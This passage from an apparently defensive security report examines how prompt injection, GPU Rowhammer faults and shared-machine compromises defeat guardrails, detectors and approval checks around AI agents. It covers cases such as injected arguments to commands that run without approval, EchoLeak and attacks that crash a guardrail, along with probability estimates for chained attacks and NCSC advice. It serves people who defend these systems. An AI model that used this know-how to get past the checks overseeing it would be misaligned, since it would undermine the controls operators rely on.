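Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) describes a related flaw in three popular agents. The agents let certain commands run without approval, but an attacker could add arguments that changed what those commands did. Trail of Bits recommends running commands in a sandbox and separating arguments so that a program can't mistake outside text for one of its options.

### Sandboxes, least privilege and failing closed

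A sandbox can limit the damage from a command without having to interpret it. When Adversa AI had the agent SWE-agent run a command to delete everything, the command destroyed a disposable container and left the host's files unchanged. But the sandbox protects only what is outside it. If developers put a cloud password inside, or let the sandbox reach the company's network, an injected command can use the password or the network. A container also shares memory chips and an operating system kernel with its host, so attacks using Rowhammer or kernel bugs may reach the host.

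Least privilege means giving each component only the rights it needs, as with the read-only database account. It limits the damage from any kind of trick, but it would have helped less against EchoLeak, because Copilot needed access to the employee's documents to do its job.

Failing closed prevents an attacker from removing a check by crashing it, but causes more outages. In a hypothetical pipeline with four checks that are each down 0.1% of the time, at different moments, the service would stop for about 35 hours a year if all four failed closed. Developers may accept the added downtime for a guardrail but not for a query enhancer.

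Failing closed also has to happen quickly. GPUThor's double-flip attack worked because the GPU took too long to shut down.

### What hardware protections leave open

Hardware protections also stop different things:

| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Memory integrity checks | Silent changes to stored data | Crashes, and false data that an authorised program writes |
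| Isolation between programs or devices | Direct access to another program's memory | Permitted message buffers, timing and some physical attacks |
| A machine with only one customer | Strangers' programs on the same chips | Poisoned packages, hijacked agents and network eavesdropping |

An integrity check that detects a change usually has to stop the computation, and an attacker may exploit this to cause outages. NVIDIA's workstation GPUs replace a row of memory with a spare after an uncorrectable error. According to Lin and colleagues, after nine such errors in one bank, the GPU reports that it qualifies for return as defective. Their attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, so an attacker might get a working card returned within a day.

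Running the guardrail on a machine with only one customer would stop the attack as Banerjee and colleagues set it up, because the attacker could no longer rent space beside the guardrail. The GPU attacks would still be possible. Lin and colleagues explicitly include an unprivileged program on a single-customer machine, and such a program could get there through a poisoned package or a flaw in the inference server.

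### Why fixing one flaw may not close a step

A defender who fixes one gadget may leave others that do the same job. Suppose each of three independent gadgets has a 0.3 probability of completing a step. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66, and fixing one gadget lowers it only to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

In a chain of three such steps, an attacker with three gadgets for each step succeeds about 28% of the time (0.66³). With one gadget per step, it would be 3%, so the substitutes make the chain about ten times as likely to work.

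The benefit of repairs depends on where the defender makes them. Three fixes spread over the three steps lower the chain's chance of success from 28% to 13%. Three fixes in one step block that step, so the chain fails, but only if the defender knows every gadget for that step. If there were a fourth with the same probability, the chain would still succeed 13% of the time.

Sometimes one change blocks every gadget an attacker could use for a step, because the gadgets share a requirement. If all three gadgets for planting false data need a database account that can write, making the account read-only lowers the attacker's chance of completing that step from 66% to zero. Patching the three bugs would take longer and wouldn't protect against the next bug found.

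### Checks that fail together

Defenders often make the opposite mistake and assume their checks fail independently. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% only if their failures are independent. If 8% of attacks read so much like ordinary work that no filter recognises them, the pair misses about 8%, and a third filter would hardly help. This fits Nasr and colleagues' finding that their attacks still got through when they combined detectors. They still consider a detector useful against unsophisticated attackers.

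Checks can also fail together because they share a machine. Three independent checks that each fail 10% of the time would all fail 0.1% of the time. If the attacker also has a 1% chance of gaining root on a machine that runs all three, the chance that all three fail rises to about 1.1%. Moving one check to another machine helps unless the same password gives access to both machines.

The October attack on LiteLLM got past two checks in a similar way, because the same internal repositories gave the attacker access to the tokens for both starting and approving a release.

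Adding a different kind of check usually protects a system better than adding another of the same kind. A detector, a read-only account and a second machine share fewer weaknesses than three detectors trained on similar lists of attacks.

### What official guidance covers

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice by David C titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It argues that comparing the two gives developers false hope, because programmers can prevent SQL injection completely but may never be able to do the same for prompt injection.

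David C therefore recommends designing a system on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes control the model. Ordinary code should limit what the model can do, and a model that reads a stranger's text should have only the rights the company would give that stranger. Under this rule, Copilot could not have read an outsider's email and the employee's confidential files in the same request. The post also warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection, and against lists of forbidden phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. A company that can't accept the remaining risk may have to do without a language model for that task.

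The post follows a European standard for AI security, ETSI TS 104 223, and notes that OWASP, a non-profit known for its widely used risk lists, ranks prompt injection first among security risks to language-model applications. The post's advice would have weakened the EchoLeak and LangChain chains, and perhaps AutoJack. But it covers only one kind of gadget and the software around the model, not hardware faults or how an attacker might combine them with an injection. NVIDIA's advice on Rowhammer covers memory errors and untrusted programs on the GPU.

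David C suggests detecting attacks by logging a model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, since an attacker will probably fail a few times before succeeding. The guardrail attack would also leave other traces, such as repeated crashes of the query enhancer and a rise in corrected memory errors. An administrator who saw only one of these traces could mistake it for an ordinary fault.
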